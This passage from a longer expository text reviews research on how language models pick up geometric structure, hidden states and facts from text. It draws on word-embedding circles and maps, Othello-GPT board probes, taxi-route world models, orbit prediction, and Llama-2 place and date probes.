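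x ≈ (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

Each extra wave improves the fit. The researchers prove that, with r waves, the best probe's squared error can fall at least as fast as about 1/r for points on a line and 1/√r for points on a map. Halving this upper limit on the error takes twice as many waves for dates and four times as many for places. This helps explain how a probe can read years and coordinates from a large model as weighted sums.

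For maps, the researchers assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them. The strongest patterns should then vary slowly across the country, dividing it first into large regions and then into smaller ones. The patterns in word embeddings and in Gemma looked much like this. In Gemma, however, they had to leave out the strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

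Psychologists had drawn such maps from text long before. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used latent semantic analysis to measure how similarly newspaper articles used the names of the 50 largest US cities. They then arranged the cities so that those with similarly used names were close together. The positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes, and counting how often the names occurred together gave the same result. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that such maps contain only relative locations, because swapping north and south leaves every distance the same. According to *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2021), researchers have also reconstructed maps from novels, including one of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. The method therefore recovers the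 geography in a text whether or not the place exists.

These maps are often coarse. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests probes on ordinary word embeddings for 5,984 places around the world, representing each place by the average vector of the words in its name. With the best of three sets of embeddings, half the predicted locations were off by more than 2,879 kilometres. The predictions were better than chance because many words are associated with a region, but within a single country they had almost no correlation with the true positions (0.13 at most).

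This is consistent with the result for US states, whose names are common and often occur together. Many of the 5,984 places are probably much rarer, and averaging the words in a name is crude because it gives "new" as much weight as "York" in New York. Still, the result shows that the co-occurrence of single words is not enough to locate an ordinary town, so a large model that can locate one must have learned something more.

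### Analogies and categories

Yes-or-no attributes such as gender and royalty lead to a different geometry from positions on a scale or a map. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) assume that a word is a list of such attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not. They also assume that each attribute multiplies the word's co-occurrence with other words by its own factor. Suppose that being royal makes a word 4 times as likely to occur near "princess" as chance would predict, and not being royal makes it a quarter as likely. Suppose also that the factor is 2 for feminine words and ½ for masculine words.

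| | Factors | Observed / expected | PMI with "princess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 4 × 2 | 8 | 3 bits |
| king | 4 × ½ | 2 | 1 bit |
| woman | ¼ × 2 | ½ | −1 bit |
| man | ¼ × ½ | ⅛ | −3 bits |

For king − man + woman, the PMI values give 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, which is the value for queen. The values also match for any other context word because the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum. The four words therefore form a parallelogram in the vectors too. In the researchers' model, the parallelogram is exact if the vectors factorise the logarithm of the ratios. If they factorise the ratios themselves, the analogies work with short vectors but can get worse as the vectors get longer.

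As with the months, analogies still work when the most direct evidence is removed. When Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" to the value expected if the words were independent, performance on Wikipedia data hardly fell. In their simulations, analogies also worked when 85% of possible combinations of attributes had no word. The theory does not cover words with several meanings, such as "bank", which appear in a mixture of contexts.

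Categories form a tree. For example, birds and fish are both kinds of animal, and animals and plants are both kinds of organism. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database of such relations, to count the steps between words. "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, through "plant". "Flower" and "bird" are four steps apart, through "plant", "organism" and "animal". Words with fewer steps between them co-occurred more often on average.

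If co-occurrence depended only on the number of steps, swapping the plant and animal branches would leave the table unchanged, so each pattern can either treat the two branches alike or give them opposite scores. On the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted, M* is 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.17 at two steps and 0.014 at four. With only "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the pattern that separates plants from animals has a strength of 1.97 + 0.17 − 2 × 0.014, or about 2.1. The pattern that separates flowers from trees has a strength of 1.97 − 0.17, or 1.8. Short vectors keep the broad division first because its pattern is stronger.

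Nava and Wyart tested this on many small trees with three levels below the top word. The strongest patterns in word embeddings matched the predicted patterns much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The same was true of the strongest patterns in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens. Nava and Wyart kept only words with a single meaning among those they studied, so ambiguous words remain untested here too.

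### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues generalised the argument to other symmetries. When a set of changes, such as shifts or rotations, leaves the co-occurrence table of a group of words unchanged, that symmetry determines which patterns are possible, and the text affects only how strong each one is.

The musical example treated the chords in 371 Bach chorales as words. A chord can be moved up or down in pitch, and a major chord can be turned into a minor one by reversing its intervals. If co-occurrence stays the same under these changes, the 24 major and minor chords should form two interleaved circles. Replacing each entry in Bach's co-occurrence table with the average over all chord pairs related by these changes still explained 82% of the variation in the table. The chord vectors matched the predicted circles with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, in the order musicians call the circle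 of fifths. The same circles appeared in a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

Their other example builds on a 2026 finding by Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich that large language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that corresponds to their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues predicted finer patterns as well, the equivalent on a sphere of waves with more cycles, and found them in the expected order in five of seven models.

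They then looked for the sphere in text. In the 17 million words from Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two objects' names was unrelated to the angle between the objects (a correlation of 0.01), because the names mostly occurred in other senses. "Cancer", for example, usually means the disease. The sphere was visible in four guides for stargazers totaling only 131,000 words, where the similarity between the objects' vectors and their true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. The largest of the seven models scored 0.92, and simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides could produce an equally good match.

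This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books for the correlation between co-occurrence and position in the sky. Such a correlation does not guarantee a sphere, but it makes one more likely. The comparison with Wikipedia is more informative, because it shows that a small amount of writing organised by position can contain a map that is missing from over a hundred times as much general text.

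### The world as people write about it

The stars also show that a learned geometry can accurately reflect human writing but mislead us about the world. Betelgeuse and Bellatrix look close together in the sky, and stargazers describe them together as the shoulders of Orion, but they are hundreds of light years apart. A sphere can represent where stars appear from Earth, but not their positions in space. A model could also learn the distances from sentences about them, but people write those less often.

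The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles on the war years that how often they appear with other years doesn't depend only on the time between them. The effect remains after dividing by how common each year is, because the wars also change which years and events writers mention together. A map made from text would probably place London and New York too close together for the same reason.

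The seasonal words associated with each month also depend on who is writing. "Ski" is associated with December in Wikipedia because most of its English-language writers presumably live in or write about the northern hemisphere. In a collection of Australian writing, the months should still form a circle in the same order, but "beach" would be on the December side.

People's choices about what to write thus both help and distort the geometry. People tend to mention things together when they are close in time, space or kind, as with neighboring months or places, which provides the regularity that the proofs require. When people mention things together for other reasons, the vectors reflect those reasons instead.

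### From word embeddings to large models

The proofs apply to word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur together. A transformer also uses the order of words and everything earlier in the passage. The same shapes appear in transformers, often with the predicted details, which is evidence that the theory applies to them too. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learned the statistics of word pairs before more complicated ones, so later training may build on the geometry of pairs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to next-token prediction and describes concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics.

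A competing explanation is that large models develop these shapes because they are useful. Arranging the months in a circle, for example, makes it easy to work out which month comes five months after November. Kiho Park and colleagues gave a similar explanation for categories. Changing a model's representation from "bird" to "fish" should not affect whether it represents an animal, so the direction that distinguishes birds from other animals should be at a right angle to the direction for animals in general. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they calculated from their co-occurrence curve alone, and concluded that usefulness does not drive the geometry.

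That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The calculation shows that the right angles can arise without being useful, but it doesn't rule out an effect of usefulness in a large model, where both explanations predict the same shape. Researchers could test this by training a model on artificial text in which the general pattern of co-occurrence puts twelve invented months in one order, but answering questions about dates requires a different order. If the model arranged the months in the order needed to answer the questions, usefulness would have shaped the arrangement.

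Large models also depart from the theory in ways that make them better at language. In word embeddings, "May" lies off the circle because the same vector also represents "may" in the sense of permission. The same distortion appears in Gemma when the input is only the name of the month. When the name follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer as the model resolves the ambiguity.

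Counts of neighbouring words also don't record who did what to whom. "Sweden beat Denmark" and "Denmark beat Sweden" add the same pairs to the table, so training an embedding on either sentence would give the same result. To predict which team goes through to the final, a model has to keep track of who beat whom.

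## How predicting sequences leads a model to track hidden states

If a newspaper reports every match of a football tournament but never prints the standings, a model that worked them out could better predict which teams appear in the report on the final. The standings are a hidden state, a situation that underlies a sequence but is never stated in it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a model must infer hidden states to predict text well. Finzi and colleagues quote his 2019 example of a murder mystery that eventually names the criminal. Sutskever said that if a model can predict the name, it must have worked out from the evidence who did it.

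### What solving the mystery is worth

Suppose a novel has eight suspects. A model that can't infer who is guilty gives each a probability of 1/8, so its loss on the culprit's name is 3 bits. A model that can infer the culprit from the evidence has almost no loss on the name. Sutskever is therefore right about a perfect predictor, as long as the evidence identifies the culprit. But this saves 3 bits on only one word, which lowers the average loss over a novel of 100,000 words by 0.00003 bits per word.

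A model can also lower its average surprise below 3 bits without using the evidence. If the least suspicious character is guilty in half of all such novels, the model can give that character a probability of 1/2 and divide the rest equally among the others, which lowers the average to 2.4 bits. Training favours any method that helps predict the name, so whether a model learns to infer the culprit from the evidence or to rely on literary convention depends on how hard each method is to learn and how often it helps.

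### Inferring what the writer already knew

Finzi and colleagues point out that a mystery writer can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, while the reader has to reason from the clues to the murderer. They reproduced this difference with a cellular automaton. A program started with a random row of 32 on-or-off cells and applied the automaton's rule four times. A model received the starting row with some cells missing and had to predict the final row, one cell at a time. The program had the missing cells, but the model could predict well only by inferring them.

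If two cells are missing, there are four possible starting rows, and a model could work out the final row that each would produce. Suppose the first cell of the final row is on in only two of these cases. If the model sees that it is on, it can rule out the other two. Once a single candidate remains, the model can predict the remaining cells with certainty, so its total surprise is 2 bits, one for each missing cell. In the experiment, the loss did fall to one bit per missing cell. The computation this took grew exponentially with the number of missing cells, as it would if each one doubled the number of candidates. With 20 missing cells, there would be over a million candidates.

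Finzi and colleagues also tried an easier kind of inference. A program made a random table giving the probability that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others, then used the table to write a sequence of 512 symbols. The model received the table with some of the symbols' probabilities missing, followed by the sequence. It could look up the probabilities in the table, but it had to estimate the missing ones from what had followed the same symbol earlier in the sequence. Models learned to look up probabilities before they learned to estimate them. They absorbed more structural information (regularities that a learner can extract and store) when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was, because a partial table required both methods.

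The program that generated the sequences never estimated anything, so the models learned an ability that the program had not used. The same could happen with text, because writers usually know more about their subject than they write down. For example, a reporter who watched a match knows the score, but a model that has read only about the crowd's mood can lower its loss by inferring the score from it.

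### Keeping several possibilities open

Often the evidence so far fits several hidden states, and the best a predictor can do is give each a probability. Suppose that a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit, and we start reading at an unknown point. The first digit we see is a 1. It is either the fixed 1, with a probability of 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 1, with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the next digit will be the random one with a probability of 2/3. The general rule is

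new probability of a state = probability of reaching it and producing the observed token / total probability of the observed token

Two different sets of probabilities over the hidden states can lead to the same prediction for the next token. After "0, 1", the random digit comes next. After "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 in the second. A model could ignore this difference without making its next prediction worse.

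In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models keep such distinctions. They first trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. If we plot every set of probabilities that a perfect predictor could assign to those states, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear probe found nearly the same fractal in the model's representations. The probe also worked on sequences not used to fit it, and it found nothing when the researchers shuffled which probabilities belonged to which sequence.

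A second process produced two random binary digits followed by a third, which was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. Any two digits are uncorrelated, so the pairwise co-occurrence that word embeddings depend on contains no information about the rule. The transformer still learned the process. A perfect predictor of this process moves between 36 sets of probabilities over the hidden states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched the distances between these sets closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

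The model therefore kept more information than it needed to predict the next token. The researchers found this extra information only when they combined the representations from all layers, perhaps because the last layer needs to keep only what affects the next token. These processes have very few hidden states, and finding information with a regression doesn't show that the model uses it. Still, the results make it less plausible that next-token training produces only a summary of likely next tokens.

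### Short-range patterns first

A clue in the first chapter can help to predict a name in the last one only if a model can use text from that far back. Models learn to use short contexts before long ones, and Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P. If a model can learn to use a token n places back only once the real correlation stands out from chance, then

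usable context ∝ P^(1/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88. Ten times as much training text should therefore make the usable context 3.7 times as long.

More context makes the next token less uncertain. The uncertainty that context can remove falls as n^(−γ), where γ is 0.325 for TinyStories. Putting the two together gives a scaling law:

loss above its minimum ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

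The exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles, so ten times as much text should remove about 35% of the excess loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. Both predictions were close to what Cagnetta and colleagues measured when they trained models on different amounts of text.

The researchers had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, so their prediction isn't quite based on text alone, although models of several designs gave similar values. They also tested the theory only up to a usable context of a few tens of tokens. Correlations between pairs of tokens cannot explain everything models learn, because Shai and colleagues' transformer learned a rule that produces no such correlations.

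Similarly, muddy boots may incriminate the gardener in one murder mystery and the vicar in another, so "boots" isn't consistently correlated with any name 80,000 words later. To connect the boots to the right name, a model has to apply a skill it learned from many other passages to new characters.

### Learning from the prompt

Models can do something like this with a few examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. A large model shown some invented words with their meanings can often use them correctly straight away, with no change to its parameters. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated which properties of training data produce this ability.

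The researchers used pictures of handwritten characters from many alphabets because they could control exactly how often each one appeared. A training sequence consisted of eight pictures with their labels and a ninth picture whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. In some sequences, called "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy its label instead. To test in-context learning, the researchers showed each trained model two new characters and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so memorised labels could not help.

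In-context learning appeared only when many of the training sequences were bursty and there were many different characters, each rare. It became stronger when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, when a character could have several labels (but only one within a sequence), and when the handwriting varied more. All these changes make memorising labels harder or less useful than looking back at the examples. As models got better at in-context learning, they generally got worse at recalling labels from training.

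Large language models can both learn from the prompt and remember what they learned in training, and Chan and colleagues found a possible reason. Bursts of rare items in the training data encouraged in-context learning, while making the characters' frequencies more uneven weakened it. But when the frequencies were close to proportional to 1/rank, a model could learn from the prompt and also remember the labels of common characters. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common.

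Text has both properties. The name "Poirot", for example, is absent from most books but appears on nearly every page of a few. The type of model also matters, since recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn from the prompt when trained on the same data.

*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) suggests that burstiness in ordinary training text may go with better performance because bursty passages contain fewer distractions. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) found that training data with many unusual cases help a model choose the right task in unfamiliar conditions, but make it generalise less well, especially when data are scarce.

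### A board that the model never saw

The best-known evidence that a model tracks a hidden state comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The moves so far determine the position, but a disc placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 30. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board, not just on the previous move.

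Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "F4". The training data included no board or rules, and the model started with no information about which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another model without the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games outside its training data, that model's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

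They then fitted probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the figure of about 27% for an untrained network. A more flexible, non-linear probe misclassified only 1.7% at best, compared with about 25% for the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that a non-linear probe might itself have computed the state of the board.

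Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by labelling discs "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) instead of black and white. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to as much as 99.6%. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a weighted sum can't convert it into a colour. These categories also let the model use the same rule for legal moves for both players.

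Interventions showed that the model uses this board. If one of the player's discs, one of the opponent's and an empty square lie in a row in that order, the player can move to the empty square and trap the opponent's disc. An edit that turns that disc into the player's own leaves nothing to trap in that row, so the move should become illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction. Li and colleagues changed a single disc in the model's representation of each of 1,000 positions, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for positions that can't arise in a real game (0.06 errors instead of 2.59), so the model was not just recalling similar positions from training. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding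 the vector for "mine" or "yours".

Othello-GPT therefore does well on the tests of whether an internal state encodes a fact, because researchers can read the board position from the state, the position is correct, and the model uses it. Other researchers have found linear representations of the board even in a single-layer transformer, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar results for chess, where editing the model's representation of a piece changes the moves it predicts as expected.

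But the internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board could. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so the model may find them using simpler cues, such as whether a square is surrounded. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves late in the game, which suggests that it uses both methods.

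### Legal turns on an impossible map

A model can make legal moves with no information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives every column the same probability is right about the legal moves in over 99% of positions.

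They therefore proposed tests that look further ahead. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi trips between Manhattan intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn. On new trips, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers also tested the models with detours, sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one.

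| Training routes | Intersection correctly read by a probe | Score for treating the same state alike (maximum 1) | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The first two models were excellent at finding routes but rarely recovered from detours. The third handled detours well, but it often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the third model's routes, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors can't explain these flaws, because the map was much better when the researchers reconstructed it from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's own error rate.

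Systematic errors, if repeated often enough, might make even a largely accurate internal map look incoherent from outside. For example, if a model's representations of two intersections were too similar, it could keep making the same wrong turn at the same place. The fault would then lie more in how the model uses its map than in the map itself, though its directions would still be wrong.

The contrast between training sets is more informative about what text can teach, and Vafa and colleagues found it in Othello too. Li and colleagues had trained one model on random games and another on championship games. The championship model failed the tests that the random-game model passed, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. Experts avoid bad positions, and a taxi on the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so their records omit many of the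 cases that would teach a model the full rules.

The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since there were 20 million random games to train on and only about 110,000 championship games. Data quantity is unlikely to explain all of it for the taxi models, because training on 31 million varied shortest routes gave no better results than training on 2.9 million plain ones, even with a much larger model.

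### Ellipses and forces

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits gets as far as Newton. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The correct law is

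force ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all of them nonsense. The same search did find Newton's law in the answers of a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

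The study used similar further training to examine Othello models. The researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the models on a few examples and checked how they labelled other games. A transformer already trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to two games with the same position (0.70 against 0.71 on a scale up to 1). The Othello models also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to output the board itself, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, so it had recovered enough of the board to predict moves.

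This can be consistent with the probe and edit results from Othello-GPT, because the two methods measure different things. A probe can find the board wherever it is in the model. Further training builds on whatever features reduce errors on the new task fastest, which may be those closest to the model's usual output, the list of legal moves. The model can therefore represent and use the board without that representation shaping what it learns next. This is still a serious limitation for developers who want to apply a model to new tasks.

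*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure on orbits to how the earlier study turned positions into tokens. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin a random embedding, so neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe on the embeddings explained only 86% of the variation in the bins' positions. A model that represents distances badly has difficulty learning a law about distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to its inputs during training so that it would learn to correct small errors before they built up.

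The new model learned different things depending on how much of the orbit it was given. With up to 100 positions, a linear probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9), which resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. With only the last two positions, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9), which resembles Newton's explanation of orbits by force.

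The Kepler-like model made better predictions. An error in one of two positions distorts the planet's apparent speed and direction, whereas an error in one of a hundred hardly changes the fitted ellipse. Training for prediction alone therefore favoured the ellipse, and the researchers got a model that represented Newton's force only by withholding the rest of the orbit. Their orbits were simpler than those in the earlier study. They also relied on probes, so they did not show that the second model uses the force to compute its predictions.

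The ellipse is a hidden state rather than a superficial pattern, because the model has to infer its size and shape from the planet's positions. The model needs nothing more as long as the planet stays on its orbit. If another star passed close by and changed the orbit, the old ellipse would no longer predict the planet's positions, though Newton's law would still apply. Training on undisturbed orbits doesn't reward a model for handling that case.

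### When shortcuts suffice

The more often a shortcut fails in the training data, the more training penalises it. In the middle of a random Othello game, changing one disc usually changes the legal moves, so a model that ignored the disc would soon make errors. In the tall Connect Four, a model can ignore hundreds of discs for most of the game. Training can also favour a shortcut that fails fairly often if the full inference takes too much computation, as it did for the cellular automaton with many missing cells.

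Predicting the murderer's name gives a model only a weak incentive to learn detective work, because it rarely has to do so. A model benefits much more from keeping track of where people are, what each of them knows and who is lying, because this helps it predict the dialogue on almost every page of a mystery, as well as in news reports and court records. A model that can solve murder mysteries has probably combined skills it learned from these more common predictions.

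Researchers could test this by taking a mystery too new to be in any model's training data and rewriting a few sentences so that the evidence points to a different suspect, without changing the characters or the style. The model's prediction should change if it is based on the evidence, but not if it is based on the convention that the least suspicious character is guilty.

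## Which facts models store, and whether they separate true statements from false ones

A model can work out who committed the murder in a novel from the clues, but it can't work out that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809, so it has to store that fact during training. Text makes this easier because people repeat important facts often and in different words. But people also repeat false claims, and next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting those too.

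### Places and dates in Llama-2

The places around the world were only one of six sets of names for which Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes. Three sets had coordinates and three had dates. For the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes gave these results:

| Names | Number | Variation explained | Error | Error with a group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 91% | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
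| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 86% | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 36% | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 84% | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 89% | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | 75% | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

Chance would give an error of 0.5. Leaving a whole century out of the probe's training data hardly raised the error. Dates lie on a single line, so a probe fitted to the centuries before and after usually only has to interpolate between them.

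The probes became more accurate through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Asking for the location in the prompt barely changed their accuracy, although putting ten random tokens before the name reduced it. The model thus seems to retrieve a location whenever it processes a place name, whether or not the prompt asks for one. This is useful because the rest of the sentence may depend on the location, and the model processes the name without access to the words that follow.

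A probe may compute much of its answer itself, by converting a country label into coordinates. *World Properties without World Models* shows that predicting each place's location as the average location of places in its country would explain 96 to 97% of the variation, more than any of the real probes did. Predicting the year somebody died from the century alone would explain almost 100% of the variation.

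Word associations supply some of this information. For example, the embeddings of eastern place names are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western place names are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Averaged word embeddings explained roughly half the variation in places' coordinates and in people's years of death. Embeddings with a separate vector for each Wikipedia article explained 79% of the variation in coordinates and 80% in years of death. On the same names, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 explained about 90% and 82%. The probe was hardly better on years of death but clearly better on places, where half its predictions were within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors.

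Within a country, the ordinary probe's ordering of places correlated only weakly with the true order (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). But fitting that probe gave little weight to differences within countries, because differences between countries account for nearly all the variation. When the study removed everything that a linear predictor could infer from the country and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. This is good evidence that Llama-2 represents more than country labels, though the rest could still be labels for provinces or regions. The same procedure on years of death gave a correlation of only 0.13 within centuries.

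When a whole continent was left out of the fitting, every probe also did worse than if it had put all the missing places at the average location. This is a harsh test, since a probe fitted without the Americas has seen no examples with longitudes that far west. Still, the probes seem to recover a rough map with some detail inside countries, and a timeline accurate to within about a century.

### Changing the map and the timeline

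These probe results don't show that Llama-2 uses the information the probes find. Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons, individual numbers inside a layer, that vary with time or place. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set this neuron to different values as the model processed a prompt that named a work and ended with "was written in 19", the decade the model rated most likely changed.

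They also held at zero the output of a neuron that tracks location. The loss rose most on words such as "Europe" in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss on that word rose by almost 2 nats, so its probability fell to about a seventh of what it had been. These were the worst cases from a large set of Wikipedia passages, and the typical effect was much smaller.

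Researchers have also edited whole representations. In *More than Correlation* (2023), they pushed the representation of a city such as Tokyo towards or away from its true coordinates. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), pushing it away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, but pushing it closer hardly helped. The researchers suggested that the model was already doing about as well as it could.

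In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) edited a model's representations of dates along a curve instead of a straight line. He fitted the curve to Llama-2-7B's representations of the release dates of songs, films and books, then added the point for a target year to the representation of a title. The model became more likely to answer with a year close to the target, though the size of the effect depended strongly on the year. Edits after about layer 20 of 32 had no effect, presumably because the model had already copied the date to the position where it predicts the answer.

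A model may also use a year without treating it as a date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found a small group of directions that link a year to the tense of a verb. In the early layers, swapping in the representation of a four-digit number unrelated to time changed the result as predicted in over 90% of cases, so those directions respond to numbers that look like years. Models do use their representations of dates and places, but the evidence is less consistent than for the board in Othello-GPT, where edits to a single disc nearly always had the predicted effect.

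### Knowing a text by heart

A model can recite a biography and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies of all these people, then on questions and answers about half of them, and tested the models with questions about the other half.

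| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The models with one biography per person had memorised nearly every word. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better on the questions. Most of its few correct answers were dates of birth, which always came straight after the name in the biographies.

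Probes showed that the model had learned something like "whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only a name. A probe applied right after the person's name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, but one applied just before the employer's name almost always could. When the model trained on five varied biographies of each person, a probe could nearly always identify the employer right after the name. If the details come in a different order each time, only the name reliably comes first, so storing every detail with the name improves the model's predictions.

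Models can learn usable facts more easily from real text than in this experiment. Adding varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people with only one, so a model could learn how to store facts from text about celebrities and apply it to people who are rarely mentioned. Mixing questions and answers into the original training raised accuracy to 86.6% even with single biographies, and the web contains many questions with answers. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a later study with similar biographies, also treats varied wording as crucial.

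People write more about what interests them, and they retell it in different words and for different purposes. An exact copy of a page adds none of this variety, which is one reason developers can delete duplicates without losing much.

### Two bits per parameter

Varied wording makes a fact retrievable, but a model also needs room for it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much room by counting the bits in their invented biographies. A date of birth was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes log₂ 67,200, or 16 bits. The other details add up as follows:

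16.0 (date) + 7.6 (birthplace) + 8.2 (university) + 6.6 (subject) + 8.0 (employer) ≈ 47 bits

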